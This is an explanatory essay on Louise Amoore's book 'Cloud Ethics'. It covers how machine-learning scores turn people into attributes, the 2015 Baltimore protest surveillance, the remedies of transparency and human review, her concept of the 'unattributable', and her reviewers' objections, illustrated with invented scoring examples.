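# Louise Amoore's strategies of the unattributable in "Cloud Ethics"

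## How algorithms turn people into attributes and close off futures

Louise Amoore is a professor of political geography at Durham University. Her background is in political science, international studies and modern languages, and she studies how governments use data and algorithms for security, especially at borders. Her earlier book, *The Politics of Possibility* (2013), traced the alliances between governments that want to secure an uncertain future and the consultants and software firms that sell them ways to do it. She has also sat on the British body that advises on the ethics of biometric technologies, and as of 2025 she directs the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life (Amoore, 2025).

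*Cloud Ethics* (Amoore, 2020) examines what machine-learning algorithms do to ethics and politics. Amoore treats the two together as "ethicopolitics", meaning the relations to oneself and to others that people now form through algorithms. The book has an introduction and six chapters in three parts, titled "Condensation", "Attribution" and "Ethics". The last chapter, "The Unattributable: Strategies for a Cloud Ethics", starts on page 154 and proposes ways to keep open what data about a person cannot contain. These proposals make little sense without the harm they respond to, which Amoore describes from the book's opening pages onwards.

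### From data to a score

Amoore gave a hypothetical example in the UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Cloud Ethics*, a public conversation with the legal scholar Fleur Johns about a year and a half after the book came out. A police force runs facial recognition on a crowd gathering to protest in London or Sydney, and the system returns a number for one person, say 0.67. That number means nothing until somebody decides how high a score must be for the police to take an interest.

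To reach the number, the system first turns the scene into features, which are measurable properties such as the geometry of a face, the place a post came from or the words in it. Amoore points out that the data would probably go well beyond faces and might include people's social media feeds. Each feature then counts towards the result according to its weight. A training procedure sets the weights. Engineers supply past examples with known or assumed answers, and the procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the results come close to those answers. A deep neural network stacks many layers of such weighted sums, so the later layers work on features no engineer chose. The final result is called the output, and the threshold is the score above which it triggers an action.

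A calculation with invented numbers shows how the weights and threshold can determine whether officers move in. Suppose someone has posted from inside the protest area (1 for yes), the post mentions the protest (1 again), and the person's face resembles a watch-list photograph to a degree of 0.4. Suppose training has produced weights of 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5, plus a constant of −1.9. The sum is 1.2 + 0.8 + (1.5 × 0.4) − 1.9 = 0.7, which a standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−0.7), converts to a score of about 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Officers move in if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.7. Lowering the weight on the wording of the post from 0.8 to 0.3 would reduce the same person's score to about 0.55, which is below both thresholds.

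This is why Amoore dislikes the usual comparison of an algorithm to a recipe. She defines an algorithm as an arrangement of propositions, in which every weight and threshold amounts to a claim about what matters and could have been different. She asks what the output might have been instead of 0.67.

### Baltimore, April 2015

The book opens with a crowd in Baltimore. Freddie Gray, a young Black man, died in April 2015 of injuries he suffered in the custody of Baltimore police, and protests and then rioting followed. Technical.ly's *Police worked with social media company to track protestors during unrest* (2016) reported on documents that the American Civil Liberties Union released in 2016, including a case study by Geofeedia, a Chicago company that mapped social media posts by location. Baltimore County police had renewed their contract with the company a week before the protests. Geofeedia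 volunteered to draw perimeters around key places, set up automated alerts and forward material to a detective's team by email and text. Police also used facial recognition to arrest people with outstanding warrants "directly from the crowd".

The case study mentions "chatter" from a high school about students who planned to walk out of class and go to a protest at Mondawmin Mall. According to the detective, police intercepted the students carrying backpacks full of rocks, bottles and fence posts. CBS News quoted a version from the same material in which the students had already hijacked a bus.

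All of this comes from sales literature. The ACLU found Geofeedia using Baltimore to advertise its product to the Los Angeles District Attorney as a way to stay "one step ahead of the rioters". Meg Gibson, a Baltimore teacher, described the scene at the mall differently in posts that Spin quoted. She wrote that riot police were already waiting, turned away the buses that took students home, and treated the students as criminals "before the first brick was thrown". Both accounts could be accurate, since they may concern different groups of teenagers, but the story of the armed students on the bus relies on the word of an officer and a vendor. Facebook, Twitter and Instagram cut off Geofeedia's access to their data after the documents came out.

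Amoore is interested in what happened to the protest once software had turned it into data, whether or not the police stopped the right teenagers. Pip Thornton, in Dwyer and O'Grady's review forum on *Cloud Ethics*, quotes a sentence from page 3 about placards that read "police terror". Protesters carried the placards, photographs of them appeared on Instagram, and a neural network extracted the words, which "became features in the algorithm". The monitoring system thus used words written to accuse the police as another signal about the crowd.

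Amoore therefore asks on page 4 what kind of political claim "not yet registered as claimable" anybody could make "if its attributes are known in advance", a question Andrew Dwyer quotes in the same forum. An attribute here is any feature of a person or thing that data record or imply, such as age, a route travelled or likeness to a group. New political claims tend to begin as demands that don't fit existing categories. A system trained on past data can register such a demand only by its resemblance to something already in the data, so it may well match an angry crowd of teenagers to an earlier riot.

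The case supports a narrower conclusion than the question suggests, because the change was only in how one institution, the police, received the protest. The placards kept their meaning for everyone who read them in the street, and people across the country heard the protest. Technical.ly's account also describes perimeters, alerts and forwarded posts, but no risk score for any individual student, so the interception looks more like keyword surveillance than like the 0.67 of Amoore's imagined system.

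### Scores made from other people

Attribution means assigning attributes to a person, often from other people's data, and treating the person accordingly. The book's subtitle, *Algorithms and the Attributes of Ourselves and Others*, refers to this use of other people's data, which Amoore thinks most people miss. Her example in the UNSW conversation is a British police force that uses an algorithm to help decide whether to release somebody from custody. The algorithm produces a score that appears to describe the person under arrest, but it weights that person's record using tens or hundreds of thousands of earlier custody decisions about other people and what followed from them.

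Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool is a documented case of this mechanism. *For cloud ethics*, a note in the journal *ephemera* that applies Amoore's ideas to the workplace, describes how the company began scoring job applicants in 2014 by patterns in a decade of résumés, most of them from men. The tool learned to favour words such as "executed" and "captured" and to mark down attendance at a women's college. A woman with an excellent record who applied in 2015 could have lost points because of who had applied before she left school.

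One person's data can also affect decisions about people who come later. Clustering algorithms, which sort cases into groups by similarity, need safe cases in order to draw the boundary around risky ones, so one traveller's successful visa application helps to define the group that excludes a later applicant. Amoore once complained to a supermarket manager about facial recognition at the till and tried to explain why deleting her image would not solve the problem. Her face would already have helped to adjust the match scores, and the adjustment would affect somebody else. Privacy law mostly gives people control over their own data, so it offers much less to someone disadvantaged by other people's data.

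### The double foreclosure

In the book, Amoore calls the resulting harm a "double political foreclosure" (p. 20), and *For cloud ethics* sets out its two steps. The system first condenses a great many possible combinations of data into a single output. An institution then acts on that output, which therefore shapes the future in advance. Emily Gilbert, another contributor to the forum, describes the two steps as reductive and pre-emptive.

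A student with a backpack at the bus stop near Mondawmin Mall at three in the afternoon might be going home, going to a job, joining a peaceful march or looking for a fight. An alert about the school reduces these possibilities to one, that the student will take part in disorder. Police then close the bus stop, which may prevent a fight but also prevents the journey home. Nobody can find out afterwards what the student would have done, because the response to the prediction has removed the evidence that could test it. If police arrest the student, the arrest can become a data point for the next system.

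Any decision reduces several possibilities to one result. An officer who stops a bus without using software has also picked one reading of the students and discarded the rest. Amoore agrees, but she objects that calculation hides the doubt that belongs to every judgement, as Jeffery (2021) explains in *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*. The officer can be asked whether she was sure, while an output of 0.67 looks like a finding. That seems right, though plenty of officers are sure of themselves too. The argument about pre-emption is stronger. A single trained model can apply the same reading to thousands of people at once, and the institutions that use it may act before any of those people has done anything.

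### Why the usual remedies leave the harm in place

Most people who worry about algorithms want rules, with good reason. Someone refused a job or held in a cell needs to know what counted against them, who is responsible and where to appeal. Codes of ethics state what a system may and may not do. Transparency rules require its owners to disclose how it works, and accountability rules make a person or office responsible for the result. New York City's algorithmic accountability bill of 2017 called for the city to publish the source code behind its automated decisions, and by 2021 Helsinki and Amsterdam were setting up public registers of the algorithms they used, with a right to human oversight. Replying to her reviewers in the forum, Amoore calls such steps important but insufficient. She compares them to human rights, which the philosopher Jacques Derrida saw as necessary but always inadequate.

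Source code cannot fully explain a learning system's output because it mostly specifies how to adjust the weights, whose values come from data. Two police forces could run identical code on different arrest records and end up with different suspects. Amoore argues that the writing of such an algorithm "substantially exceeds that source code" and extends into the scattered data of everyone it has drawn on (p. 88, quoted by Erin McElroy in Society and Space). Her main legal example, as Guha reports in *Louise Amoore, 'Cloud Ethics'*, is *United States v. Kevin Johnson*, where examination of the code revealed no racial prejudice. Amoore locates the possible harm in the repeated calculation of a likelihood ratio, a number that compares how well two rival explanations fit the evidence. An advocate of transparency could answer that the weights and training data should be published too. That would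 help anyone contesting a result, but one output would still stand in for a person's possible futures.

Amoore's argument about bias began during fieldwork, when she was surprised to find that computer scientists working with border and immigration officials spoke of bias as useful. They meant the weighting of one signal over another, which a model needs to produce any output. Amoore therefore holds that algorithms "categorically require bias and assumption to function in the world" (p. 74, quoted by Guha), and that nobody can remove bias as if it were one faulty step in a series. Guha illustrates this with an example from the media scholar Safiya Noble. Google changed the sexualised search results for "black girls", but searches for Asian girls or Latinas still returned similar material.

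"Bias" here can mean either that a model tells signals apart, as it must, or that it treats one racial group worse than another, and the first doesn't entail the second. Developers can measure a gap in error rates between groups and shrink it, which matters a great deal to people in the groups with higher error rates. Amoore does not deny this, and she calls the legal challenge that got nationality data removed from a British visa algorithm necessary, though insufficient. Her stronger point, which doesn't depend on the ambiguity, is that a custody score could be equally accurate for every group and still treat each person's future as settled by other people's pasts.

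Amoore questions whether keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve what the system recommends, is a safeguard against that, though she told Johns that she completely understands the appeal. First, she doubts that "the human" in the phrase includes everybody. Following the feminist theorist Donna Haraway, she thinks it has usually meant a small, mostly white and male fraction of humanity. Second, the person in the loop isn't separate from the machine. When surgeons she interviewed about robotic cancer operations said "we", they told her they meant the surgical team and the robot. Border guards and radiologists also come to see their own work differently once they do it with risk scores and image recognition. Finally, humans are already in the system through the residue of all those past decisions, which a reviewer doesn't examine when checking the latest output.

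Human review is still useful, because an officer who can overrule a score of 0.67 will sometimes spare somebody a wrongful arrest. But the officer sees that person as a score, and decides whether to accept or reject it. Amoore would rather extend responsibility to the many points where people chose data, adjusted parameters or set thresholds. That is a problem for the person under arrest, who needs someone in particular to complain to, and Gilbert asks in the forum whether the approach avoids holding anyone to account for what algorithms do. Amoore's reply depends on a distinction between a full account of an output, which she thinks nobody can give, and a partial one, which she thinks people can demand.

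## Reopening an output: apertures, weights and opacity

Much of Amoore's last chapter concerns the moment when a system produces its output and the other possibilities drop out of view. She pictures that moment as an aperture, from the Latin *aperire*, to open. A camera's aperture lets in some light but keeps most of it out, and Amoore thinks an algorithm does both at once. In a passage from the introduction that Dwyer quotes in the review forum, she calls the aperture "an opening that is simultaneously a narrowing" (p. 16). *For cloud ethics* quotes a later description, "a means of dividing, selecting, and narrowing the focus of attention" (p. 162).

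The opening is real, because facial recognition can find one face in more video than any police force could watch. But it does so by discarding almost everything else in the picture, including any sign of why the person was there. Amoore adds in the same note that such systems do not "meaningfully differentiate the sources of their input data" (p. 160). For example, words on a protest placard and the same words in an advertisement can end up as the same feature.

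Amoore asks her readers to "dwell for some time with the aperture of the algorithm" (p. 162, quoted in Felix Maschewski and Anna-Verena Nosthoff's 2021 German review in *Behemoth*). Her reason is that politics, in a phrase Jeffery quotes, is "the impossibility of resolving all problems with a solution" (p. 161). When people disagree about whom to admit at a border, a single number can make their political argument look settled.

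A score of 0.67 hardly looks like certainty. In *Doubtful Algorithms*, the manuscript of an article published in 2019, Amoore grants that a model contains many doubts in the form of weighted probabilities, but argues that they disappear once an institution acts on the score. The threshold is probably more to blame than the output, because an officer who sees only a red flag can't see the doubt that a score of 0.67 still shows.

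### The trace of the rejected alternative

Amoore takes this phrase from the English novelist John Fowles, whose *The French Lieutenant's Woman* has more than one ending. She told Johns in the UNSW conversation that Fowles described sensing, as he wrote, the other directions his story could have taken. She wants people to see an output the same way, as one of several possible results.

The alternatives to an output can sometimes still be inspected. A random forest, one of the methods Amoore discusses, grows many decision trees from random samples of the data. Each tree sends a case left or right at a series of forks until it reaches an answer, and the forest combines the answers. If 67 trees out of 100 vote to flag a traveller, anyone with access to the model can trace the forks that led the other 33 to vote differently. A deep neural network has no such record of differing votes. The alternatives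 to its output are mostly settings that engineers tried and dropped, or never thought of trying. Amoore writes that scientists and novelists alike choose between such alternatives "with partial knowledge" and without being sure where the path leads (p. 98).

Maschewski and Nosthoff doubt Amoore's comparison with writing. They argue that a novel stays open to many readings, whereas a predictive policing system forces a definite result on the person it concerns. They're right about the difference, but it also helps explain why Amoore wants the traces back.

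Her own extension of the idea to the pandemic is less convincing. When Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's former chief adviser, gave evidence to MPs, the committee saw a photograph of a planning whiteboard with the question "who do we not save?" Amoore told Johns that the question struck her as a kind of parameter, and that a rejected path could have meant avoiding 180,000 deaths. But people wrote that question in plain words. Although machine learning may have influenced how they thought about the answer, as she suggests, a policy that ministers reject differs from a pathway that a model discards, and the people who rejected it are much easier to identify.

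### The weight of a weighting

Amoore demands that an algorithm "carry the weight of its weightings" (p. 163). Jeffery calls this perhaps the book's most ambitious and controversial point and explains it through counterterrorism. Adjusting the weights changes how many innocent people a system wrongly identifies as targets. Because an adjustment that looks technical could therefore mean more civilian deaths, the weights should be treated as ethically serious.

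An invented visa system illustrates the stakes in a less lethal setting. It scores applicants by adding the weights of three attributes: 0.30 for an earlier visa refusal, 0.25 for a job held for less than a year, and 0.12 for a travel route common among people who overstayed. An applicant with all three attributes scores 0.67. If engineers retrain the model on newer cases and the weight for an earlier refusal falls to 0.26, her score falls to 0.63.

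| Weight on earlier refusal | Score | Threshold of 0.65 | Threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.67 | Flagged | Not flagged |
| 0.26 | 0.63 | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The applicant is the same in every row. An officer who sees only 0.67 can't tell that somebody decided to count earlier refusals, which may penalise the applicant for an official's mistake years ago. Somebody also set the employment threshold at one year, so a job of eleven months counts fully against her and a job of thirteen months doesn't count. The weights depend on which past cases the engineers used and what they treated as the right answer in each. If they used earlier officers' decisions, the model learned to imitate officers rather than to predict who will overstay.

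The threshold may depend more on staffing than on risk. Amoore quotes two machine-learning practitioners, Ted Dunning and Ellen Friedman, who advise balancing the detection of unusual cases against "alarms at a rate for which you can handle making a response". She found something similar when she interviewed designers of deep-learning models for border control. One designer, who said he "plays with" his neural networks, took an experimental model to the uniformed border team in the next building to test it against the outputs they wanted. The designers then adjusted weights in one of the hidden layers, which sit between input and output, and watched the risk scores move towards or away from the target.

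Those hidden layers make the demand harder to meet than the visa example suggests. Each of the three visa weights has a plain meaning, but a deep network can have hundreds of millions of weights, and nobody can say what most of them mean individually. Jeffery reports that scientists have cautioned against politicising the weights for this reason, and Amoore answers that this is why the weights matter. The scientists have a point about single weights, since a public inquiry into one of them would make little sense. Yet a border agency can measure how many more people it wrongly stops after the weights are adjusted, and can ask who approved the change, without knowing what any one weight means.

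Maschewski and Nosthoff make the more basic objection that the demand rests on a category mistake. Responsibility belongs to someone who has to make a decision that no rule settles and then answer for it. An algorithm feels no burden and can't answer for a decision, so telling it to carry the weight may in practice only lead engineers to add and refine variables. The demand therefore fails if taken literally, but it works better as a demand on the people who train, buy and use the system. Amoore's 2021 reply to her reviewers partly supports that reading. In it, she writes about the residues of police violence lodged in recognition algorithms, and the work still needed before algorithmic futures "carry the full burden of their politics".

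In the chapter, Amoore also plays on "weight" and "wait" (p. 164). In the forum, Till Straube, a geographer at Goethe University Frankfurt, lists the pun among several places where she builds an argument on a double meaning. In her article, Amoore connects doubt with hesitation through the Latin *dubitare*, so the pun plausibly means that a heavy decision should also be slow. However, a slow decision usually burdens the applicant. People whom a visa system flags already wait while others go through.

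### Ethics and morality

Amoore next separates ethics from morality (p. 165), drawing on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze's reading of the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. As Guha summarises the distinction, morality applies a pre-existing code, while ethics concerns particular encounters and the relations they create.

Deleuze illustrates the difference with Spinoza's interpretation of Adam and the forbidden fruit. Adam thinks God has forbidden him to eat it, but on Spinoza's account God has only revealed that it will poison him. The fruit is bad for Adam because of what it does to a body like his, not because it is evil in itself. To know this, Adam has to understand how the fruit and his body combine.

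For Amoore, the moral question is "what algorithms may or may not do" (p. 165, quoted by Straube). A moral rule for the visa system might forbid it from counting earlier refusals. An ethical inquiry in her sense would examine how the system links the applicant to thousands of earlier ones and how it affects the officer who reads the score. It could find harm in a system that breaks no rule. But it could also go on indefinitely, while a rule at least gives the applicant something to cite in an appeal.

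Amoore locates cloud ethics in the "encounters, arrangements, and combinations" that generate the algorithm (p. 165). Maschewski and Nosthoff reply that programmers are present at most of those encounters, but the people the system judges are not. An ethics located there may leave the programmers in charge of it. Maschewski and Nosthoff would start instead from the people whom algorithms observe, disadvantage or condemn. Amoore could say that these people are present through their data, though that gives them no way to object.

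### Opacity and partial accounts

Amoore begins with an algorithm's opacity, which most critics treat as an obstacle to remove before anyone can judge the algorithm, because she thinks people are opaque too. She draws on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that nobody can fully explain themselves. Other people, and a language we didn't choose, shape us before we can tell any story about it. Butler concludes that "a certain opacity persists" in every account, and that ethics depends on this. People who know that they can't fully explain themselves have reason not to demand full explanations from others, and to stay answerable anyway. Amoore infers that the problem of opacity is older than algorithms, which made it easier to see.

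On this basis, Amoore distinguishes full accountability from a partial account. Full accountability would trace an output to an identifiable source, such as an author or a piece of code, and explain it completely. A partial account describes some of the conditions under which the output emerged (p. 9). For the visa applicant, it might include the choice of past cases, the retraining and the reason for the threshold, without claiming to be complete.

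Amoore's main example of a partial account is the physicist Richard Feynman's part in the inquiry into the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Feynman asked the specialists to write their own estimates on slips of paper. In Amoore's telling, the engineers who worked on the rocket seals wrote 1 in 25 and those on the orbiter's engines wrote 1 in 200. No one's estimate was close to NASA's. Feynman also put a piece of rubber seal in iced water at a public meeting and showed that it lost its resilience in the cold.

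Amoore says Feynman aimed more to dramatise how incalculable the risk was than to correct NASA's number. The story fits ordinary accountability at least as well. The number was badly wrong. The engineers who made the seals had warned against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and managers set the temperature data aside. Feynman's slips of paper helped because they pointed to a bad decision that particular people had made. Amoore also sees that the exercise would be hard to repeat. She wonders whether anyone could ask computer scientists to write down the probability that their piece of a machine-learning system will fail, when the system uses its errors for further training.

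### Gilbert's objections and Amoore's reply

Emily Gilbert, a geographer at the University of Toronto, objects in the forum that attention to the opacity of algorithms may distract from their effects, so that nobody has to answer for what algorithms do once in use. She also finds it "less clear" how the approach addresses racial and other biases. McElroy similarly asks how anyone would concretely reduce the harms after mapping an algorithm's many authors.

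Gilbert's third objection, about war, is that armed forces also value what Amoore values in algorithms, the way they exceed what their designers intended. Gilbert's example is the generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks compete until one can produce convincing fakes. Such networks can add a bridge to a satellite image where no bridge exists. American military planners worry about false maps and about China's progress, and have responded by investing more. Telling them that algorithms are partial and unruly won't deter them, since they are investing partly to master that unruliness.

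In her reply Amoore accepts that locating responsibility is fundamental, and says that partial accounts "extend and multiply" the places where people can demand it. She then discusses Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google supplied image recognition to analyse drone footage. Google employees protested in 2018, and the company let its contract lapse. Amoore calls the protest necessary but far from sufficient, because it separated military from commercial work and did not challenge the underlying science (p. 146).

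Her evidence is the Dexterity Network, or Dex-Net, a project funded by both Google and the US Department of Defense (p. 77). According to the University of Sussex's *The Attentiveness of Machines*, Dex-Net trains a neural network on an archive of three-dimensional scans so that a robot can recognise an object and work out how to grasp it. Amoore argues that a company can leave a weapons programme and still develop the forms of recognition that weapons need, even through a project that looks harmless beside a drone. She would be equally suspicious of Amazon's moratorium on police use of its facial recognition, and would ask which other forms of recognition spread while the company appears to be holding back.

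The point about Maven is good, but it leaves much of Gilbert's first objection unanswered. Someone whose relative dies in a drone strike needs to know who approved the target. A longer list of places where responsibility might lie helps only if somebody at each of them has a duty to answer, and Amoore doesn't say in her reply who would impose that duty. On race, she argues that the violence goes far beyond what "bias" usually means and candidly concedes that "there is much work to be done here", but she doesn't answer Gilbert's question about remedies.

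The third objection gets the weakest answer. Dex-Net shows that military and civilian research overlap, which Gilbert never disputed. The overlap even helps Gilbert's case, since a defence ministry would want to fund a technique that can move from a warehouse to a battlefield. Amoore also says that Dex-Net extends the violence of war into ordinary public space. Shared funding and techniques can't establish this on their own, and the same reasoning would condemn most computer vision research.

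### What interpretability research can explain

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its outputs from its weights and internal activity. Their results can be used to test Amoore's claim about opacity, although she does not make this comparison. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported for Anthropic's interpretability team that a complete explanation of a neural network had proved difficult, but that partial tools were already in use.

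Amoore's practical advice holds up well against this. Researchers with full access to the weights have not managed a complete explanation, and they find incomplete ones useful. Better methods may still produce a complete one. But Amoore, following Butler, makes the stronger claim that no account of any kind can ever be complete, which the pace of laboratory progress can neither prove nor refute.

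The invented visa system helps separate two meanings of "opacity". Its mechanism is completely transparent, since anyone can add three numbers, but no one can learn from the sum why earlier refusals count or who chose the threshold. Interpretability tools deal with mechanisms, while Amoore's partial accounts are mostly about origins. An agency could disclose much about those origins today from its own records, so some of what looks like opacity in her sense may be secrecy. Maschewski and Nosthoff warn that talk of unavoidable opacity suits technology companies, which have long called their algorithms proprietary to avoid answering for them.

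The analogy between people and algorithms also has a limit, because an engineer can rerun a model as often as necessary with one attribute changed, while nobody can rerun a border guard's decision that way. Without the earlier refusal, the visa applicant's score falls from 0.67 to 0.37, well below either threshold. This result is a partial account that she could use in an appeal and that an independent expert could check.

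Checking matters because a partial account can also mislead. An agency could disclose that it had retrained the visa model on newer cases and leave out that it had set the threshold to suit its staffing. Amoore gives good grounds for demanding partial accounts but no equally good way to tell an honest one from a convenient one.

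## The unattributable and how the book ends

If the border agency published an honest account of its visa model, including who chose the threshold and why, the applicant would learn a good deal about how the agency arrived at 0.67. But she would still appear in it only as an earlier refusal, a short job and a travel route. Amoore's last chapter takes its title from what such a list leaves out, which Amoore describes as "never fully enclosed within the attribute and its output" (p. 158, quoted by McElroy).

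The unattributable is whatever a set of attributes, or an output drawn from them, cannot fully capture about a person or group. Amoore isn't claiming that attributes are false; the applicant really has held her job for less than a year. By the unattributable, Amoore mostly means potential. In the UNSW conversation she described the harm as reducing "to a single output, the potential of a person", whether that person is claiming asylum or sitting an exam.

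### Anonymity, missing data and unknown authors

Being unattributable is different from being anonymous. The agency could delete every name and passport number from its files and score the applicants exactly as before, because the model uses only their attributes. An anonymous applicant can therefore still be denied a visa through attribution, and even a person whose name everyone knows has a future that no record determines.

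The unattributable also differs from data that nobody has collected yet. Perhaps the applicant left her previous job to nurse her father. The agency didn't ask about this, but it could add a question to the form, and her answer would become a fourth attribute. A question couldn't find out what she will go on to do with people she hasn't met, because she doesn't know that herself.

The unattributable is easily confused with an act whose author is unknown, because Amoore also uses "attribution" for authorship. In her third chapter she asks who writes an algorithm, and *For cloud ethics* discusses "the unattributability of authorship", meaning that nobody can trace a harmful result to one responsible person. That claim concerns the agency and its suppliers, whereas the last chapter's concept concerns people like the applicant. Even if the agency knew exactly which official set the threshold,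 the applicant's future would be just as open. The distinction matters in practice because a software vendor would gladly present its own untraceable responsibility as a deep truth about human beings.

### Inventing a people

Critics can't defend the unattributable by describing it in detail, since the description would be another list of attributes. Amoore instead wants them to fabulate and "invent a people whose concrete particularities are precisely unattributable" (p. 158).

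Fabulation means making up a story. The French philosopher Henri Bergson used the term in 1932 for the mind's capacity to imagine spirits and gods, which he thought helped hold societies together. Deleuze gave it a political meaning in the 1980s. One of his examples was the Quebec film-maker Pierre Perrault, who persuaded the inhabitants of an island in the St Lawrence to revive a beluga hunt they had given up decades earlier. The islanders told stories about the hunt as they carried it out, and Deleuze thought they were creating a shared identity more than recovering an old one. He argued that an artist from a colonised or minority group often couldn't speak for a people, because no united people existed yet, but that art could help create one.

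Amoore extends the idea to machines. In her reply to the reviewers, she calls the cloud chamber "fabulatory". In this device, which the physicist Charles Wilson developed in the early twentieth century, subatomic particles leave visible trails of condensation. She argues that by showing what nobody had been able to see, the chamber brought into being "a community, a people, a science". A visa model does something comparable when it groups certain applicants as likely overstayers. They have never met and may have little else in common, and the group didn't exist until the model created it, but the agency then treats it as real.

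This probably explains why Amoore writes that a critical method "must also fabulate". A critic who challenges the model on behalf of an existing category, such as the young or the citizens of one country, relies on an attribute the model may already contain. The people Amoore wants critics to imagine have no defining attribute. They might begin with a few flagged applicants, a traveller whose safe record helped to flag them, and an officer who has started to doubt the scores. A model built to find overstayers would never group these people, who share nothing until they take up a common cause.

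Thornton likes to think of fabulation as an antidote to tabulation, the sorting of the world into tables. Amoore finds this opposition too neat, and replies that double-entry bookkeeping and statistical datasets also depended on inventions, such as the bell curve. She is probably right about the history, but then fabulation isn't good in itself. Nationalist movements also invent a people, and often decide who belongs by descent or language. Amoore's condition rules out those that do, since descent and language are attributes. It doesn't settle who gets to invent the people, or whether the flagged applicants would recognise themselves in the result.

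### The last three pages

Near the end of the book, Amoore writes that a cloud ethics must find "ways of being together that resist the algorithmic forces of attribution" (p. 170, quoted by Thornton). An earlier passage helps explain what she means. There she asks for political claims "not already recognized on the existing terrain" of privacy, association and assembly (p. 81, quoted by Dwyer). Freedom of assembly protects people who decide to meet, but it gives little protection against a model that groups people who have never met, or one that flags everyone on a march as a risk without interfering with the march.

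On the next page Amoore describes the person an algorithm presents to a decision-maker as "an attributive other who is never singular" (p. 171), since other people's data are in the score. Each time this happens, she says, "we" must "amplify the unattributable". Amplifying makes something already present louder, so the instruction doesn't require anyone to find a hidden fact about the applicant. In her reply, Amoore connects amplifying with refusing to infer people's futures from calculation and with drawing attention to the points where machine learning fails to settle a question. For the officer, that could mean asking how much of the 0.67 comes from other people's histories, and then treating the application as undecided.

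The book's final claim is that attributes do not exhaust what people may become together (p. 172). The word "together" matters because a friendship, a trade union or a protest depends on how several people respond to one another. No one person's past record contains those responses, even though her habits may be a fair guide to what she will do next month.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

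1. An algorithm deals with people only as attributes, many of them drawn from other people's data.
2. Attributes record what has already happened, or what somebody has inferred from it.
3. What people may become, above all together, depends partly on relationships and claims that don't exist yet.
4. So no set of attributes, and no output, exhausts what people may become.
5. An institution that acts on an output as if it did can prevent some of those futures.
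6. New political claims come out of such futures, and a society ought to leave room for them.
7. So an ethics of algorithms should amplify what attributes leave out.

More data would make little difference, because the agency would still know only the applicant's past, even if her profile matched no one else. Such a profile could in principle be quite short, since thirty-three yes-or-no attributes allow about 8.6 billion combinations, which is more than the number of people alive.

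A harder test of the argument is a model that is right about overstaying 999 times in 1,000. Someone at the agency has still defined the question, and the model predicts only whether each person will overstay. It could be right about almost everybody and contain nothing about the tenants' association that one of them later founds. A determinist might say that a sufficiently complete record of everyone would be enough to predict the association too, in which case step 3 is false. Amoore could answer that acting on a forecast changes the outcome, since an applicant whom the agency turns away never arrives. That answer works against border agencies, but not against a perfect observer who keeps the forecast private. No border agency is such an observer, so the objection seems to have little practical importance.

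The argument is hard to refute, but steps 1 to 4 also apply, with small changes, to a passport, a census form or a doctor's notes, all of which leave out most of a person's life. Those steps therefore give no reason to think a border model is worse than any of these records. The case against the model depends almost entirely on step 5, and whether that step holds depends on ordinary facts about the system, such as how serious the consequences of the score are and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

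People often need their attributes, too. Under the 1951 Refugee Convention, an asylum seeker has to show a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion or nationality, which means asking a state to recognise an attribute. Amoore's wording allows for this, because a person can claim an attribute without being reducible to it, but "amplify the unattributable" would still be poor advice for someone preparing for an asylum interview.

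### Whether anyone can stand outside

Straube takes the unattributable to mean "positions outside the algorithm" from which people can make political claims, but Amoore replies that none of us "can stand outside of the algorithm in order to adjudicate" its ethics. Straube's reading is natural, since something that no attribute encloses sounds as if it must be somewhere else. In her next paragraph, Amoore calls the unattributable a "resistant terrain". She sees the difficulty and asks what potential for resistance remains if there is no outside.

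She gives two reasons for thinking there isn't one. Everyone's data help to build algorithms, and critics share the algorithms' concepts. Amoore recognises clustering, inference and classification from her own training as a social scientist and political theorist, so she finds it hard to treat them as a foreign way of thinking. Jeffery adds a case from the book about self-driving cars. Engineers may program a car to put children's lives first in a crash, but whether the car treats somebody as a child depends on earlier algorithmic outputs, so the algorithm supplies the terms of the decision as well as the decision itself.

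None of this shows that algorithms contain everything about anybody. A daughter can't judge her family neutrally, but there is more to her than being a daughter. On Amoore's terms, a resistant terrain is possible as long as "no outside" means only that nobody is a neutral judge. The unattributable would be a part of people's lives missing from the data, and the people who act on it would be in the data like everyone else. Straube's "outside" is the wrong word for this, though Amoore's "terrain" suggests it, because a terrain is a place where someone could stand.

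The position would fail if "no outside" meant that algorithms set the limits of what anyone can perceive. Nobody could then notice the unattributable or write about it. Jeffery's summary leans towards this stronger claim, but events in Baltimore count against it. Meg Gibson, the teacher at the mall, watched the same events that Geofeedia's customers were monitoring that afternoon and saw children who couldn't get home.

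A more serious difficulty is that acting on the unattributable tends to produce new attributes. If the flagged applicants form an association, the agency can add membership to the model, much as the Baltimore placards became features. Amoore told Johns in the UNSW conversation that surprise and turbulence are a "positive force" for deep neural networks, because they supply variety to learn from. Amplifying something also makes it easier to record. So the terrain exists, but nobody can expect to hold it for long. Amoore seems to accept this, since she said in the same conversation that trying to keep one's data out of these systems is "probably futile" and still necessary. In her favour, a membership list shows who joined the association but not what its members will decide next.

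### Who profits from attribution

Thornton doubts that resistance is possible while companies make so much money from attribution. She studies the market in words that Google runs through its advertising business, where a word's meaning matters less than the audience it can bring to an advert. Whole industries exist to combine scattered data points and use the result to target people. She therefore argues that any discussion of ethics has to start with the companies that own the systems. She also cites Google's AI ethics research team, which had just lost its two leaders in disputes with the company.

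Amoore concedes that she doesn't treat the technology companies as the main place to look for accountability, although Amazon and Palantir both appear in the book. She thinks the situation is "somewhat more serious" than a few gatekeepers running public life. Her reason depends on a broad sense of "economy", from the Greek *oikos*, or household. In this sense, an economy of attribution covers the sorting of populations, clusters and households by their attributes, whoever does it and whether or not anyone profits. The book therefore distinguishes "Cloud I", the data centres and companies that one could find on a map, from "Cloud II", the ways of perceiving and recognising people that spread through them. Amoore believes critics have concentrated too much on Cloud I.

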